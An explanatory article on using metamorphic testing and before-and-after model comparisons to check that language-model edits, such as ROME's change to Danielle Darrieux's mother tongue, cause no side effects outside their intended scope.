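# Metamorphic testing of model edits: checking with transformed prompts that a change stayed within its target

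## Model edits, test oracles and metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing is a way to check software when nobody can easily look up the correct output. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as a correct program's would. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the technique for conventional programs such as search and routing code. In the newer field of model editing, researchers try to change what a trained language model answers on one matter without retraining it or changing anything else. It is hard to establish whether an edit has left everything else unchanged, and metamorphic testing is one possible way to check.

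### What an intervention changes

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and on its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each prompt. An intervention is any deliberate change to the weights or activations.

A weight edit overwrites some of a model's weights by direct calculation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented an editor, ROME, that picks a layer that matters for recalling a fact and changes a single matrix there. The other weights stay the same, but that matrix is also used to recall other facts. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that the same parameters can support many pieces of knowledge, so even a narrow update may disturb some of them.

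Fine-tuning resumes training on a small set of new examples, and each step adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired answers more likely. Fine-tuning alone does not confine the change to one fact. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with plain fine-tuning of one layer and with a constrained version that limits how far each weight can move. Developers also fine-tune for much broader targets than a single fact. For example, OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences so that it would follow instructions better (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*).

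Unlearning aims to stop a model from producing certain information, such as a person's private data. Developers often do this by fine-tuning, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, treat it as part of model editing. For a tester, it differs from other edits because an unlearning request may specify only the answer that must disappear and not what should replace it, whereas a request to edit a fact includes the new answer.

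An activation intervention changes a model's intermediate values while it runs, without changing its weights. Meng and colleagues used one to find where a model recalls a fact. They gave it a prompt about the Space Needle, added noise to the subject's representation so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle", and then restored individual clean activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Other researchers add a fixed vector to the activations to push a model toward a certain tone or away from a topic. When they stop adding it, the model behaves as it did before.

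### Target, scope and side effects

The target of an intervention is the behavior or fact it is meant to change. Changing one fact should change the answers to many prompts. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true label the edit affects. For example, if an edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, its scope includes rephrasings of "Who is the UK PM?", the question of where Boris Johnson is the PM, and the true-or-false claim that Theresa May is the UK PM. Any other prompt is out of scope, and its answer should stay the same. A change in behavior on an out-of-scope prompt is a side effect.

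Yao and colleagues put the requirement into a formula. Write f for the model before the edit, f′ for the model after it, and yₑ for the new answer. A successful edit satisfies

f′(x) = yₑ for every in-scope prompt x, and

f′(x) = f(x) for every out-of-scope prompt x.

The in-scope condition is a little too simple. It fits paraphrases of the edited question but not everything that follows from the new fact. For example, the right answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is the UK, not Boris Johnson. The out-of-scope condition is difficult because someone has to say where the scope ends, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. They use "hard out-of-scope" for prompts that closely resemble the edited one but whose answers should not change. These prompts are the obvious places to look for side effects.

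Many editing methods try to prevent side effects during the edit itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, write the general goal as a sum of two losses. The first penalizes the edited model for missing the new answers. The second, multiplied by a weight λ, penalizes it for departing from the original model's predictions on a sample of unrelated text, typically from Wikipedia. The second loss protects behavior on that sample, but only testing can show how far the protection extends beyond it.

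### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior of the system under test. The oracle problem arises when no practical procedure of this kind exists. Chen and colleagues, who credit the point to Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), illustrate it with a program that finds the shortest path through a network. Anyone can confirm that the path it outputs exists, but confirming that no shorter one exists, in a network of any size, is about as hard as the original problem.

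Systems that learn from data are especially prone to this because, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing*, people build them to answer questions whose answers they do not already have. Language models add further difficulty because many different answers to one prompt may be acceptable and, as Zheng and colleagues note, the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs.

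The oracle problem hardly arises for the edited question, since whoever made the edit chose the answer. Outside the edit's scope, no one has a list of right answers that comes close to covering what users might ask. Correctness would also be the wrong standard there, because if the model was wrong about a country's capital before an unrelated edit, a confined edit leaves that mistake in place.

Barr and colleagues describe two substitutes for a full oracle that are relevant to model edits. A tester can use known relationships between the desired outputs, which is metamorphic testing, or compare the system with a previous version of itself. Anyone who has kept a copy of the unedited model can use both.

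### Metamorphic relations

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication from an input relation Rᵢ to an output relation Rₒ. For a program f and two or more inputs,

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

A metamorphic relation requires that whenever inputs are related in a specified way, their outputs are also related in a specified way. The tester usually starts with one input, the source, and transforms it into another, the follow-up. The relation is violated when the inputs are related as required but the outputs are not.

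The sine function gives a small example, because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. If the source input is x = 1, the follow-up input is π − 1, or about 2.1416. A tester can compare the program's two outputs without knowing the sine of 1. If the program returns 0.8415 for the source and 0.8391 for the follow-up, the difference is too large to be rounding error, so at least one value is wrong. Matching outputs would not prove that the values are correct, because a program that returned twice the sine would also satisfy the relation at every x.

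The output relation does not have to require identical outputs. In the network example of Chen and colleagues, the tester asks for the shortest path from x to y, then from y to x. If the links work in both directions, the two lengths must be equal, although the paths may differ. Their faulty program reported a length of 34 on a small graph, and reversing the query exposed the error. On a large graph, the length would be hard to verify directly.

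With language, the source might be "What is the capital of Australia?" and the follow-up "Which city is Australia's capital?" The input relation is that one question paraphrases the other, and the output relation is that the answers agree. Cho and colleagues report a violation of this kind in a version of GPT-4 that was asked whether one sentence follows from another. The model answered "neutral" for the original text and "entailment" for a paraphrase. On inspection "neutral" was right, but they could detect the fault without knowing that.

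In the sine example, arithmetic confirms that 2.1416 equals π − 1 to the digits given, but deciding whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original takes judgment, and one that shifts the meaning produces a false alarm. Cho and colleagues kept the instruction to the model fixed and transformed only the text it was to process. A role-play framing or an extra turn of conversation changes the instructions themselves, so a tester who uses one needs a separate reason to expect the same answer.

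Relations also differ in what they require of the output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied two types of test from metamorphic testing to commercial systems that rate the sentiment of a text. An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same. If a tester swaps one place name for another in a tweet to an airline, the sentiment rating should not change, but Google's system failed 20.8% of such tests. A directional relation requires a specified change, or at least forbids a change in the wrong direction. If a tester adds "You are lame." to the end of the tweet, the rating should not become more positive. Google's system failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases; a test counted as failed if the score rose by more than 0.1.

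A directional relation can also specify the new output exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues took a pair of questions about the population of England and replaced "England" with "Turkey" in one. A system that detects duplicate questions must then classify the pair as not duplicates. This test is stricter than the one on tweets, which a system could pass by ignoring the insult.

### The running example: Danielle Darrieux

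Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each with a false statement for an editing method to insert into a model. They chose false statements that the model had scored as unlikely, so that a successful edit would reflect a substantial change. One edit changes the model's completion of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" from "French" to "English". Darrieux was a French actress, so a tester who checked the edited model against an encyclopedia would mark the successful edit as an error.

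Three prompts show what the edit should and should not do.

| Prompt | Scope | Required answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is | In scope | English |
| Michel Rocard is a native speaker of | Out of scope: another subject, same kind of fact | Whatever the model answered before |
| The profession of Danielle Darrieux was | Out of scope: same subject, another kind of fact | Whatever the model answered before |

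The Rocard prompt would catch an edit that also made the model identify other French people as English speakers, and the profession prompt would catch one that damaged the model's other answers about Darrieux. An editor can do well on one prompt and badly on the other. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SERAC, an editor that stores edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide when they apply, preserved 89.3% of answers about neighboring subjects but only 33.1% of answers to unrelated questions about the edited subject. This is probably because the classifier had learned to rely too heavily on the subject's name.

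Some prompts are hard to classify. The CounterFact record that *CollabEdit* (2024) reprints also contains "Danielle Darrieux was born in". If the edited model completes this with "London", it has either gone beyond the edit or drawn a fair inference from it, and the edit request does not specify which. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" as a sample paraphrase, which is similarly ambiguous. A native speaker of English can come from France, so an edited model that answers "French" has not clearly failed.

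The example also supports directional relations. If we add "not" to the end of the edited prompt, as Liu and colleagues do, the model should no longer answer "English".

### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers usually score an edit on three measures, which Yao and colleagues define as averages over test prompts. Reliability is the share of edited prompts on which the edited model gives the new answer. Generality, which they call generalization, is the same share over paraphrases of those prompts. Locality, or specificity, is the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the edit leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

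Their results show why locality has to be on the list, because fine-tuning would have scored higher than ROME if judged on the edited fact alone. On CounterFact, with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, fine-tuning only the layers that ROME identifies scored 99.90% on reliability, 97.53% on generality and 1.02% on locality. ROME scored 99.80%, 86.63% and 93.61%, respectively.

Definitions of locality vary. *HoReN* (2026) compares the original and edited models' outputs token by token, without using a correct answer. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) is more lenient. It measures how often the original model's predictions appear among the edited model's top five. The neighborhood score of Meng and colleagues uses only the edited model's probabilities, and counts the Rocard prompt as a success if "French" is more probable than "English". An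 edit that changed the top answer from "French" to "Italian" could therefore pass. GPT-2 XL scored only 78.1% before any edit.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the formula. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that researchers choose a range of out-of-scope inputs in advance because there may be infinitely many. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, Meng and colleagues measured accuracy on unrelated facts drawn from a large pool. The unedited model scored 24.2%, and models edited with seven methods scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Meng and colleagues concluded that the measure was not sensitive to damage, which is more likely to appear on neighboring subjects.

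Generality tests a metamorphic relation on the target: the new answer must persist when the prompt is paraphrased. The standard locality test checks whether the model's answer to a prompt outside the target is the same before and after the edit, without transforming the prompt. An edit could therefore score perfectly on all three measures even if the edited model answered "English" about Michel Rocard when a user rephrased the question or put it inside a role-play.

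## What software testing learned about metamorphic relations

Researchers have studied metamorphic relations since 1998, mostly on programs far simpler than a language model. They can plant a fault in such a program and check whether a relation exposes it, so the best measurements of the method come from this work.

### From successful tests to new ones

Chen and colleagues introduced metamorphic testing in 1998 partly to address the oracle problem. They also objected that testers set a test aside once the program had passed it. They proposed assuming that the program still contained a fault, considering which mistakes programmers usually make in that kind of code, and using the passed test to build another aimed at those mistakes.

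One example is binary search, which finds a key in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain it. If the program correctly reports that a key is at position k, the tester then searches for the entries on either side of it, which should be at positions k − 1 and k + 1. The faulty program in the example skipped an element whenever it moved to the upper half of the list. It found the original key but failed on both neighbors.

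Another example is a program that solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b. The order of the equations does not affect the solution, so the program should return the same x after two rows of A and the matching entries of b are swapped. The faulty program solved the original system correctly but reported that the reordered one had no solution. A variable with the wrong starting value made it choose the wrong pivot, the entry it divides by at each step. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have revealed the fault, so the relation was useful even though the output could be checked directly.

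In their 2018 review for *ACM Computing Surveys*, Chen and colleagues' definition also requires a metamorphic relation to be a necessary property of the algorithm. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is a necessary property, but it does not qualify because it concerns only one input at a time. Differential testing does not qualify either, because it compares different versions of a program on the same input.

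The definition allows the follow-up input to depend on the output for the source input. For example, if the shortest path from a to b passes through c, the shortest distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the distance from a to b. The tester cannot choose c until the program has returned the first path. A multi-turn test of a language model has the same form if the second prompt quotes the model's first answer.

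### Compilers, benchmark programs and learning algorithms

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and nobody can confirm that a large translation is correct just by reading it. The 2018 review describes how Le and colleagues tested GCC and LLVM, two popular C compilers. They ran a program on some input, deleted the statements that had not executed, and compiled the shortened program. The two programs should behave identically on that input. With this one relation, they found more than 100 faults. Tao and colleagues had also applied metamorphic testing to compilers but found only one fault in GCC and one in another compiler, UCC. Chen and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the choice of relation matters a great deal.

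They also report new faults in three of the seven programs in the Siemens suite, a set of small programs that researchers had been using to compare testing methods for two decades. An earlier survey by Segura and colleagues counted about 295 real faults that metamorphic testing had detected. These counts show that the method works on real software, but not how many faults it misses.

Machine learning was an early application of metamorphic testing. *Using JML Runtime Assertion Checking to Automate Metamorphic Testing* (2008) proposed the technique for scientific and machine learning programs whose correct output nobody can know in advance. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the same year, Murphy and colleagues described six changes to a program's input data that could serve as the basis for relations, including adding a constant to every number, reordering the data and removing part of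 it. Dwarakanath and colleagues later used relations of this type on image classifiers and detected 71% of the bugs they had injected.

Many of these relations test code that implements a learning algorithm. The algorithm's definition determines whether, for example, the order of the training data should matter. Someone testing a trained language model has no such definition for deciding whether a role-play framing should change an answer.

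### Mutation analysis

To measure how many faults a set of relations misses, researchers need programs with known faults, which they create through mutation analysis. A tool makes many copies of a working program, called mutants, and introduces one small change into each, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. A relation "kills" a mutant if the mutant's outputs violate the relation on at least one test. The set's score is the share of mutants that its relations kill.

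Some mutants behave exactly like the original program despite the change in the code. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, so researchers try to remove them before computing the score.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, used this method to compare metamorphic relations with a full oracle. They generated 4,733 mutants from five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. For each program, two teams of four to seven computer science students looked for relations. After three hours of training in metamorphic testing, each student worked alone for up to 90 minutes per program.

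They found 99 distinct valid relations and 11 invalid ones, which the trainers discarded. The valid relations immediately exposed three real faults in the published code of two of the programs. Liu and colleagues repaired these faults before creating the mutants, so that every starting program satisfied every relation.

They then compared three ways of detecting a faulty mutant, each with up to 1,000 test cases. Without an oracle or any relations, a tester notices a fault only if the program crashes. With an oracle, here the original program, the tester notices any difference in output. Metamorphic testing should fall between the two. If n_c is the number of mutants detected by crashes alone, n_o the number detected with the oracle and n_m the number detected with the relations, the score is

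M = (n_m − n_c) / (n_o − n_c).

For example, if 100 mutants crash, the oracle exposes 500 and the relations expose 460, then M = (460 − 100)/(500 − 100) = 0.9, which means the relations close 90% of the gap between crashes alone and the oracle.

| Program | Mutants | Valid relations | Average number needed for M ≥ 0.9 | M with all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 698 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
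| Automaton minimization | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Multiple knapsack | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
| Sparse matrix multiplication | 212 | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Set cover | 258 | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

Three to six relations were enough on average, even when chosen arbitrarily from those the students found. Some scores exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs were new test cases, and a few of them exposed mutants that the oracle's 1,000 random inputs had not.

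Individual relations were much less dependable. Only 19 of the 99 reached 0.9 alone, and 14 scored below 0.1. The programs were also small and single-purpose, and the students already understood the algorithms. Liu and colleagues expect that systems with several distinct functions may need more relations. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, so three to six is a poor guide to how many relations a model edit needs.

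### Why different relations work better together

The weakest sets of relations in the study tended to contain relations that tested the same property of the program. To find out whether variety helped, Liu and colleagues asked four people experienced in metamorphic testing to sort each program's relations into groups of similar ones. The researchers then compared sets that took one relation from each of several groups with random sets of the same size.

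The varied sets killed more mutants on average, and their results fluctuated less. Both improvements were statistically significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program. With all four assessors' results pooled, the varied sets were more consistent for all five programs, but the gain in average kills was significant for only three.

The assessors disagreed about what counted as similar. One sorted the 16 relations for automaton minimization into four groups, and another into 13. Chen and colleagues note in their review that diversity still had no formal definition.

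Having more people look for relations is a practical way to get variety. In 30 of 51 cases, the relations one student found for a program were enough to reach a score of 0.9. Reaching that score took the pooled relations of one to three students on average, depending on the program.

### Which relations to run first

Regression testing is retesting a program after a change to check that the change has not broken anything. Checking a model edit for side effects is the same kind of task. Each metamorphic relation adds test runs, so a tester with limited time needs to know which to try first.

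Srinivasan and Kanewala (2021), in *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing*, tested two ways of ordering metamorphic relations. The fault-based method uses records from the previous version of the program. It starts with the relation that exposed the most faults, then repeatedly adds the one that exposed the most faults the chosen relations missed. The coverage-based method works the same way, but counts the lines or branches of code that each relation's tests execute.

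They tried both on BBMap, which aligns DNA and RNA sequences, IBk, a nearest-neighbor classifier, and LingPipe, which finds biomedical terms in text. They ordered the relations using mutants from one mutation tool and scored the order on mutants from another.

The fault-based order worked best. Its first relation alone killed 218% more mutants than a randomly chosen one for BBMap, 187% more for IBk and 29% more for LingPipe. The benefit depended on how much the relations differed. For BBMap, the best relation killed 60% of the mutants and the worst killed 3%, so a poor first choice left many mutants undetected. For LingPipe, even the weakest relation killed 58%. The coverage-based order was sometimes slightly worse than a random one for LingPipe, because most of the relations executed similar parts of the code.

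A team that edits the same model repeatedly could apply the fault-based method by ranking relations by the side effects each exposed after earlier edits. This would help only if new side effects resembled old ones. Srinivasan and Kanewala used different mutation tools for ranking and scoring, but every mutant was a single small change to code, so their results provide little evidence about less familiar faults.

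### Faults that satisfy the relation

Liu and colleagues argue that a few relations might be enough. Suppose a program should compute a polynomial f but computes a different polynomial g. The two can agree on no more inputs than the larger of their degrees, so a few random inputs will almost certainly reveal the difference. Liu and colleagues treat each check as analogous to a metamorphic relation.

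The analogy is imperfect because a tester needs to know the correct value f(x) to check g(x) against it, whereas a metamorphic relation only compares the program's outputs with each other. A faulty program can therefore satisfy the relation on every input.

The program P(x) = 2·sin(x), which passed the earlier sine test, shows how this happens. The table shows whether P satisfies three relations at x = 1.

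| Relation | Values at x = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P(π − x) = P(x) | 1.6829 and 1.6829 | Satisfied |
| P(−x) = −P(x) | −1.6829 and −1.6829 | Satisfied |
| P(x)² + P(π/2 − x)² = 1 | 2.8323 + 1.1677 = 4.0000 | Violated |

In the first two relations, the factor of 2 appears on both sides and cancels, so they hold for every x and no source input can expose the fault. In the third relation, the factor becomes 4 and does not cancel. The sum is 4 for every x, so any single test exposes the fault.

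A metamorphic relation is a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. A violation proves a fault, but faulty programs may satisfy the relation too, and it cannot detect those that do so on every input. Adding another relation helps only if it rules out some of the faulty programs that the others accept. The first two sine relations, though different, both hold for every constant multiple of the sine, so using them together still cannot reveal a scaling error.

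The three relations together do not single out the sine function, because −sin(x) and sin(5x) also satisfy them. Adding the known value sin(π/2) = 1 excludes −sin(x) but not sin(5x). Simpler checks can catch errors that the relations miss. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is not a metamorphic relation, but it would have caught 2·sin(x) at x = 1.

A model edit can produce the same kind of fault. Suppose the edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue also makes the model answer "English" about Michel Rocard, however the user phrases the question. The answers to all the paraphrases agree, so they satisfy a paraphrase relation even though the edit had a side effect.

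Yu, Mang and colleagues (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, give an example from signal processing. The discrete Fourier transform converts a sequence of N numbers x₀, …, x_{N−1} into frequency components

X_k = Σₙ xₙ · exp(−2πi·kn/N),

where i is the imaginary unit. One valid relation is that adding a constant c to x₀ adds c to every X_k. In their faulty program, the 2 in the exponent was a 1. For the input [1, 0, 1, 0] it returned [2, 1, 0, 0], when the correct answer is [2, 0, 2, 0]. After they added 1 to the first number, it returned [3, 2, 1, 1]. Every component had risen by 1, so the program passed.

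Adding the constant to the first number did not expose the mistake because that number has n = 0, which makes its exponent zero whatever the coefficient is. Changing it therefore never tests the part of the code that contains the mistake. Adding the constant to the second number would have exposed the mistake, because the expected change in X_k is then c·exp(−2πi·k/N), which depends on the coefficient. Comparing the program with a correct implementation would also have found the fault.

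### The choice of source inputs

A relation that can expose a fault will do so only on suitable source inputs. Suppose a sine program is correct for inputs between −10 and 10 but returns 2·sin(x) outside that range. The third sine relation can detect this fault, but not if every source input lies between −5 and 5.

Researchers have paid less attention to choosing source tests than to the relations themselves. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites a count by Segura and colleagues in which 57% of the source tests in earlier studies were random and 34% came from existing test suites. Random inputs are reasonable for a function of one number but less suitable for a model edit, because most prompts are unrelated to the edited fact and damage is more likely in neighboring prompts.

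According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work found that good relations make the program behave very differently on the source and follow-up inputs. If both inputs take the same path through the code, a fault on that path may affect both outputs in the same way, so that the relation still holds and the test misses the fault.

### When the relation itself is wrong

*Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) requires a good relation to be correct for all valid inputs and able to detect faulty behavior. A high mutation score is evidence only of the ability to detect faults, because a relation that every program violates, including the correct one, would kill every mutant. Researchers therefore need to check their relations on the original program before scoring them, as Liu and colleagues did.

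Errors in a metamorphic relation can be easy to overlook, even in arithmetic. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tested a small calculator on 100 pairs of random digits. One of their relations was that multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 should increase their sum. The addition function violated it in 1% of the tests, although the code was correct. Both inputs in those tests were 0, so the sum stayed at 0. The relation would have failed far more often if the inputs had included negative numbers.

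Another relation required the result to stay the same when the tester added a constant to both inputs. This relation holds for subtraction but not addition, and the addition function violated it every time.

Duque-Torres and colleagues propose recording the inputs and verdict of each test and searching the records for patterns, such as violations that occur only when both inputs are 0. Testers can use these patterns to decide where to look, but they still have to judge whether the program or the relation is at fault. If the program violates a relation every time, Duque-Torres and colleagues assume that the relation does not apply, but only after a tester has looked for obvious faults. Without that step, testers would blame the relation even when the program was wrong on every input.

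Relations based on what users expect are harder to judge. The 2018 review describes tests of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new item according to the most similar items in its training data. Users expected that the order of the class labels would not affect the result. The program violated this relation, but investigation showed that the algorithm itself did not guarantee it, so the violation reflected a mismatch between the algorithm and its users' expectations rather than a programming error.

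Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, welcome relations that go beyond the necessary properties of algorithms. Such relations let testers apply the method more widely, but a violation of one does not prove that the program is faulty.

### From exact relations to language

A tester who uses sin(π − x) = sin(x) can prove the relation, calculate the follow-up input and compare the program's two outputs. If the program is deterministic, an exact relation like this gives no false alarms, because only a fault can make the outputs differ by more than rounding error.

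The test must allow for rounding because computers store most real numbers approximately. At x = 0, the follow-up input is π. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the stored value of π is slightly too small, so a correct sine function returns about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 0. A test requiring exact equality would report a violation. Testers avoid this by setting a tolerance, which they can base on the known precision of the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues describe a testing framework for machine learning programs that uses thresholds in the same way to reduce false alarms.

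With a language model, the tester has neither a proof nor a known margin of error. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with a model that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. If the tester changes "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", the label should stay the same. This relation is reasonable for those three labels, but a model that predicts star ratings could rightly rate the second sentence higher. Whether the relation holds therefore depends on the task as well as the meaning of the words.

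Comparing the outputs is also harder. A strict comparison flags acceptable answers that differ only in wording, while a loose one may miss real changes. Variation between runs can cause false alarms too. Zheng and colleagues note that differences in software and hardware can produce this variation even when the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

Many violations in an edited model may have nothing to do with the edit, since the original model could have produced them too.

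## Comparing the model before and after the change

A tester who has kept the unedited model can run it on the same prompts to see which violations it also produces. Each test then has four outputs to compare, one from each model for each of the two prompts.

### Four outputs from two models

Let f be the model before the intervention and g the model after it (written f′ in the earlier formulas). A transformation T, such as a paraphrase or a role-play framing, turns a source prompt x into the follow-up prompt Tx. The four outputs are f(x), f(Tx), g(x) and g(Tx).

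A within-version check is an ordinary metamorphic test that compares one model's answers to the two prompts, either f(x) with f(Tx) or g(x) with g(Tx). A cross-version check compares the two models' answers to one prompt, either f(x) with g(x) or f(Tx) with g(Tx). The standard locality test compares only f(x) with g(x).

Cross-version checks are a form of differential testing. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) fed randomly generated programs to several C compilers and investigated whenever their results differed. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes how engineers at Google use the method to run two versions of a system on the same input.

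Outside the scope of a model edit, the old answer should stay whether it was right or wrong, so the old model is the proper reference. McKeeman's warning that knowing a result has not changed "serves no purpose unless the result is known to be correct" holds for a tester who is looking for errors. McKeeman also recommended differential testing for new software that must duplicate the behavior of an existing program, which is much closer to checking an edit.

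*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports a related weakness. When several neural networks serve as references for one another, the comparison accepts any wrong answer that they all give. An edited model shares most or all of its weights with the original and will probably share most of its mistakes too. Cross-version checks miss those shared mistakes, but they are not side effects of the edit.

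### Patterns on out-of-scope prompts

Suppose x is the prompt "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of" and T puts it into a role-play where the model is a quiz-show host. The edit concerned Danielle Darrieux, so both prompts are out of scope. The answers in this table are invented to show seven possible patterns.

| Pattern | f(x) | f(Tx) | g(x) | g(Tx) | g(x) = g(Tx)? | f(x) = g(x)? | f(Tx) = g(Tx)? |
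|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effect | French | French | French | French | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistent side effect | French | French | English | English | Yes | No | No |
| Side effect on Tx only | French | French | French | English | No | Yes | No |
| Side effect on x only | French | French | English | French | No | No | Yes |
| Inherited violation | French | Italian | French | Italian | No | Yes | Yes |
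| Side effect behind an inherited violation | French | Italian | French | English | No | Yes | No |
| Violation removed | French | Italian | French | French | Yes | Yes | No |

The consistent side effect satisfies the relation, as the doubled sine did, but either cross-version check exposes it.

If the side effect appears only on Tx, the edit passes the standard locality test because the answer to the plain prompt has not changed. The relation and the cross-version check on Tx both detect the side effect. This is the main reason to transform prompts when testing an edit.

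In an inherited violation, the relation fails on g, but the edit did not cause the failure. These violations are probably common. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models that nobody had edited for the study, and on average 18% of the tests failed. A tester who checked only the edited model could easily mistake such failures for damage from the edit.

Subtracting f's violation rate from g's would remove inherited violations from the total, but it would also hide some side effects. In the sixth row, the edit changed the role-play answer from "Italian" to "English", but both models violate the relation, so the difference is zero and only the cross-version check on Tx detects the change.

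In the last row, the edit made the model more consistent and, in this case, more accurate. A developer may welcome this change, but it is still a side effect under the strict requirement that out-of-scope answers stay the same.

### When a violation is the same event as a changed answer

In the third row, the relation and the cross-version check on Tx give the same verdict. This must happen whenever the original model satisfies the relation and the edit leaves the answer to the source prompt alone. Those two conditions are

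f(x) = f(Tx) and f(x) = g(x).

Together they imply that g(x) = f(Tx). Replacing g(x) with f(Tx) in the relation then gives

g(Tx) ≠ g(x) if and only if g(Tx) ≠ f(Tx).

The edited model therefore violates the relation exactly when its answer to the transformed prompt has changed from the original model's. This follows by logic alone and requires exact equality. If the tester measures a distance between answers and both conditions hold only to within ε, the distance from g(Tx) to g(x) and the distance from g(Tx) to f(Tx) can differ by up to 2ε. A problem may then appear in one check but not the other.

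The same reasoning covers directional relations that fix the new output exactly, but it only partly covers looser ones, such as the earlier relation that adding an insult to a tweet must not make its sentiment rating more positive. If f satisfies this relation and f(x) = g(x), a violation in g still proves that the transformed tweet's rating has changed. But the rating could also change without a violation, for example by falling further than before, so the cross-version check is stricter.

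When either condition fails, the two verdicts can differ, as they do in several rows of the table. For out-of-scope prompts, the cross-version checks are then the ones to trust, because Tx is itself out of scope and g should answer every such prompt as f did. As long as f is available, the transformation mainly supplies new inputs, and the relation adds little to the verdict. The relation can still help with diagnosis by distinguishing a side effect that appears in every phrasing from one that depends on the framing.

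Comparing the model before and after the change makes bad transformations less harmful. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real faults. Most of the false alarms came from limits of metamorphic testing on natural language, such as transformations that alter the meaning. If a paraphrase of the Rocard prompt accidentally asks about his nationality, f(x) and f(Tx) may rightly differ, but f(Tx) and g(Tx) should still agree. The transformation can change the prompt's meaning as long as it keeps the prompt outside the scope of the edit, though the result is more informative if users might plausibly write such a prompt.

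### Where the relation is still needed

The original model does not provide the correct answers to in-scope prompts. After the Darrieux edit, the original model f still answers "French" and the edited model g should answer "English", so agreement between them means that the edit has failed. The edit request supplies the answer to the edited prompt, and the metamorphic relation justifies expecting the same answer to a paraphrase or a role-play version.

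The relation is most useful when the request does not include a new answer, as can happen with unlearning or with fine-tuning a model to refuse a type of prompt. In both cases, f shows the behavior the developer wants to remove. A tester can still require that if g withholds the information when asked directly, it also withholds it in a role-play.

The old model helps in interpreting failures. Suppose f answered "French" to the plain Darrieux prompt but could not decode an encoded version of it. If g then fails to answer the encoded version with "English", that is weak evidence against the edit, because g may also be unable to decode the prompt.

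People who change a model can usually still run the old version, because they can save the old weights or stop adding a steering vector. Customers of a hosted model may have neither option. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. An unannounced change in the infrastructure may have caused the failure, but a single changed result could also be ordinary variation between runs.

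Saved answers are a partial substitute for the old model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen set of tests whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change, and comparing the results with earlier baselines to find new factual errors or weakened refusals. The text does not have to be identical. But saved answers cover only the recorded prompts. If a tester invents a new role-play framing after the old model is no longer available, only the within-version check on g remains, and it cannot separate inherited violations from new ones.

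Testing of self-driving software is a close precedent for using all four outputs. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, CoCoMagic, that runs a source scenario and a modified one on two versions of a driving system in a simulator. One illustrative relation requires the car to slow down when visibility falls. CoCoMagic searches for scenarios in which one version violates the relation more than the other.

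They added relations because a difference between versions does not show whether the update made the car less safe. A system fine-tuned for city traffic is supposed to drive differently, so its old behavior cannot be the standard, just as f cannot be the standard for in-scope prompts. However, the search can miss an update that changes the car's behavior in both scenarios but leaves the relation intact, because the difference in violation is then zero.

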